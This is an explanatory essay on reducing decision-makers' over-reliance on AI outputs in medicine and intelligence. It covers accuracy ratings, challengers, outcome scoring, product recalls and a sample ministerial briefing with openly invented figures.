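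Showing physicians accuracy information alongside AI advice improved their performance in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that 72 physicians, all trained in AI, worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green accuracy rating for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

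The trial did not measure the effects of the two kinds of help separately. The light for each case probably mattered more, because a reader can't work out from one average figure which three recommendations to doubt.

The ratings came from three language models from different families, which limits how far the result generalizes. Models can easily detect an error that a researcher has planted, but they are much less likely to detect one they would have made themselves, and leading models share many of their errors. An agency could therefore put a green light on the mistakes that all its models make. For an important alert, a rating from an analyst who has looked at the picture would be safer.

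### Experts and challengers

Hughes and colleagues suggest drawing technical experts for high-stakes meetings and briefings from the government's network of chief scientific advisers. But nobody has published a test of whether such help leads to better decisions.

It would be easy to test whether an expert helps officials judge AI findings. Two groups of officials could work through the same scenario, one with an expert and one without, using a mix of sound and flawed AI findings. If the group with the expert simply accepted more of both kinds, the expert would have reassured the officials without informing them. This could well happen if the expert helped build the system. A scientific adviser who understands machine learning in general may also know nothing about how a particular detector performs in snow.

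An official whose job is to challenge analysis looks for reasons why a product might be wrong. American agencies have analytic ombuds, but these officials mainly handle complaints. According to ODNI's directive, its ombuds is a senior executive with no other post in the office. Analysts can approach the ombuds in confidence about bias or poor tradecraft, though those at other agencies normally have to try their own agency's procedures first. The directive does not require the ombuds to challenge papers before they go out, and it offers readers no similar service.

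A challenger is useful only if their objections are right more often than random ones would be. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are wrong and the challenger objects to 30. Picking 30 at random would catch about six of the wrong alerts, while a good challenger might catch 15. Keeping this count would also identify a challenger who objects to everything, whom colleagues will soon ignore. In Birmingham, someone with access to the original sources and the authority to hold back the report could have done more than another sceptic in the meeting.

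### Scoring past products

An ODNI directive requires every agency to run a programme that evaluates its products against the analytic standards, and to use the results to improve training. One of the standards is accuracy, and the directive notes that clear wording makes it possible to check accuracy later. But it does not require anyone to compare judgements with what happened, so a paper can get high marks for sourcing and argument even if its judgements turn out to be wrong.

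By scoring its judgements against outcomes, an agency could show decision-makers how often its "likely" comes true with and without AI, which no course can do. If judgements made with AI were right 80% of the time and those made without it 70%, the agency would need about 300 scored judgements of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation produced 235 assessments and briefs in a year. If each contained three checkable judgements and half of the papers used AI, it would produce enough judgements in under a year, though many outcomes would take longer to become known.

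The results should also go to readers. A minister learns more about how to interpret a "likely" judgement from seeing once a year that, say, 62 out of 100 came true than from most lectures on uncertainty.

### Recalling products that were wrong

Intelligence agencies can recall faulty products. On 20 February 2026, the CIA's director ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, according to a CIA press release (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them in a review of hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review led by Ellis reached the same conclusion.

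The stated grounds for the recall were poor tradecraft and a lack of independence from political considerations, and had nothing to do with AI. A board that advises the president chose what to recall, and people will disagree about whether the recall removed bias or introduced it. A recall of AI-generated intelligence should rest on a fault that is easier to verify, such as a detector mistaking shadows for aircraft.

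Still, the episode shows that an agency can publicly withdraw several finished intelligence products at once, years after publication. The process can also be slow. The three products that the CIA released in redacted form dated from 2015, 2020 and 2021, so the oldest had been in circulation for 11 years. The press release does not mention any effort to contact the people who had read them.

A useful recall would have to be much faster and reach each reader. The agency would name the claim that was wrong, say what it now believes, and ask whether any decision had relied on the claim. The recall would also have to cover later papers that repeated it. If the agency only marks a product "withdrawn", readers still remember the original account and have nothing to replace it with.

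The 2026 defence act may help a little, since it now requires an official report to list every product that someone has referred to the ombuds or a similar official in the past year. But people are unlikely to complain about an AI error that reads well and fits their expectations, so products with such errors will probably not appear on the list.

### A twenty-minute briefing

Suppose software reports two missile launchers in a forest near the border and sends the alert straight to a defence minister. The minister has an hour to decide whether to close a port within range, and some advisers want to strike the launchers. A briefer who knows the system could use 20 minutes like this (all the figures are invented):

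| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The minister writes down how likely the alert is to be right and what to do about it. |
| 2–5 | The briefer explains that software found the launchers and that no analyst has looked at the picture. |
| 5–9 | The briefer gives the record. Analysts later checked 50 forest alerts and found 20 correct. On open roads, 46 of 50 were correct. In forests, the software also misses about a third of launchers. |
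| 9–12 | The minister sees two pictures, one of a real launcher and one of a timber lorry that the software took for a launcher. |
| 12–15 | The briefer goes through the other evidence. A second alert came from the same software and the same picture, so it adds almost nothing. An intercept about fuel is independent but would also fit an exercise. |
| 15–17 | They discuss what can be checked in time. An analyst can examine the picture in 20 minutes, and a drone can arrive in 50. |
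| 17–20 | The minister answers three questions, revises the first estimate and decides. |

The briefing leaves out how neural networks work because, unlike the record, that would not change the decision. If leaving the port open to real missiles would be four times as bad as closing it unnecessarily, the threshold for closing it is a 20% chance that the alert is right, so an alert with a 40% chance can justify closure. The same alert falls far short of the 90% needed for a strike if hitting the wrong target is nine times as bad as missing a launcher.

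Asking "Is that clear?" would be a poor check, because almost everyone says yes. The briefer could ask these questions instead:

1. If ten alerts like this came in tonight, how many would you expect to be real? (About four.)
2. The software has found nothing in the next valley. Is the valley empty? (Not necessarily, because it misses a third of launchers in forests.)
3. If this alert had come from an open road, how sure would you be? (Much surer, at about nine in ten.)

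The third question matters most because a minister who would distrust the road alert just as much has learned to be suspicious of the software without learning when suspicion is warranted.

Comparing the minister's estimates from the start and end of the briefing is a further check. If the minister wrote 90% at the start and says 40% at the end, they have probably taken in the record. A drop to 5% would be an overreaction. The minister's next actions are also evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) argues that people's behaviour along the way can show over-reliance even when the final result does not. A minister who orders a strike without waiting for the analyst has not absorbed the briefing, even if the launchers turn out to be real.

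These checks catch a misunderstanding before it does harm, but a minister can pass by repeating numbers heard ten minutes earlier. To test whether the briefing itself works, an agency would have to try it on many officials, using both true and false alerts, and compare their results with those of officials who spent the same 20 minutes reading the ordinary file.

### Whether it is worth training ministers

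A sceptic would say that ministers are too busy for training and will have changed jobs before it helps, so effort should go into better intelligence products and into ministers' staff.

Much of the evidence supports scepticism about training. Physicians remained vulnerable to bad advice after twenty hours of training, while a rating beside each recommendation helped. Printing a probability range next to "likely" helps every reader, including new appointees. A minister's private office reads the papers first, and its staff can learn which questions to send back. Congress has also put more work into AI systems than into the people who read their output. The 2026 defence act orders a Pentagon team to set standards for testing AI models, and it also requires policies on testing standards for the intelligence agencies.

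Even with better products, a minister must decide how much certainty is enough to close a port or launch a strike, and staff cannot make that decision for them. Staff can also fail, as they did in Birmingham. The sceptic's argument counts against long general courses given months in advance, but much less against a 20-minute briefing on the decision at hand, repeated for each new minister.

The argument is weakest for commanders who receive machine-generated alerts, often with no staff in between and no time for a briefing. They have to learn beforehand how often such alerts are wrong. They are also easier to train than ministers, because armed forces already send officers on compulsory courses and can make passing one a condition of command.
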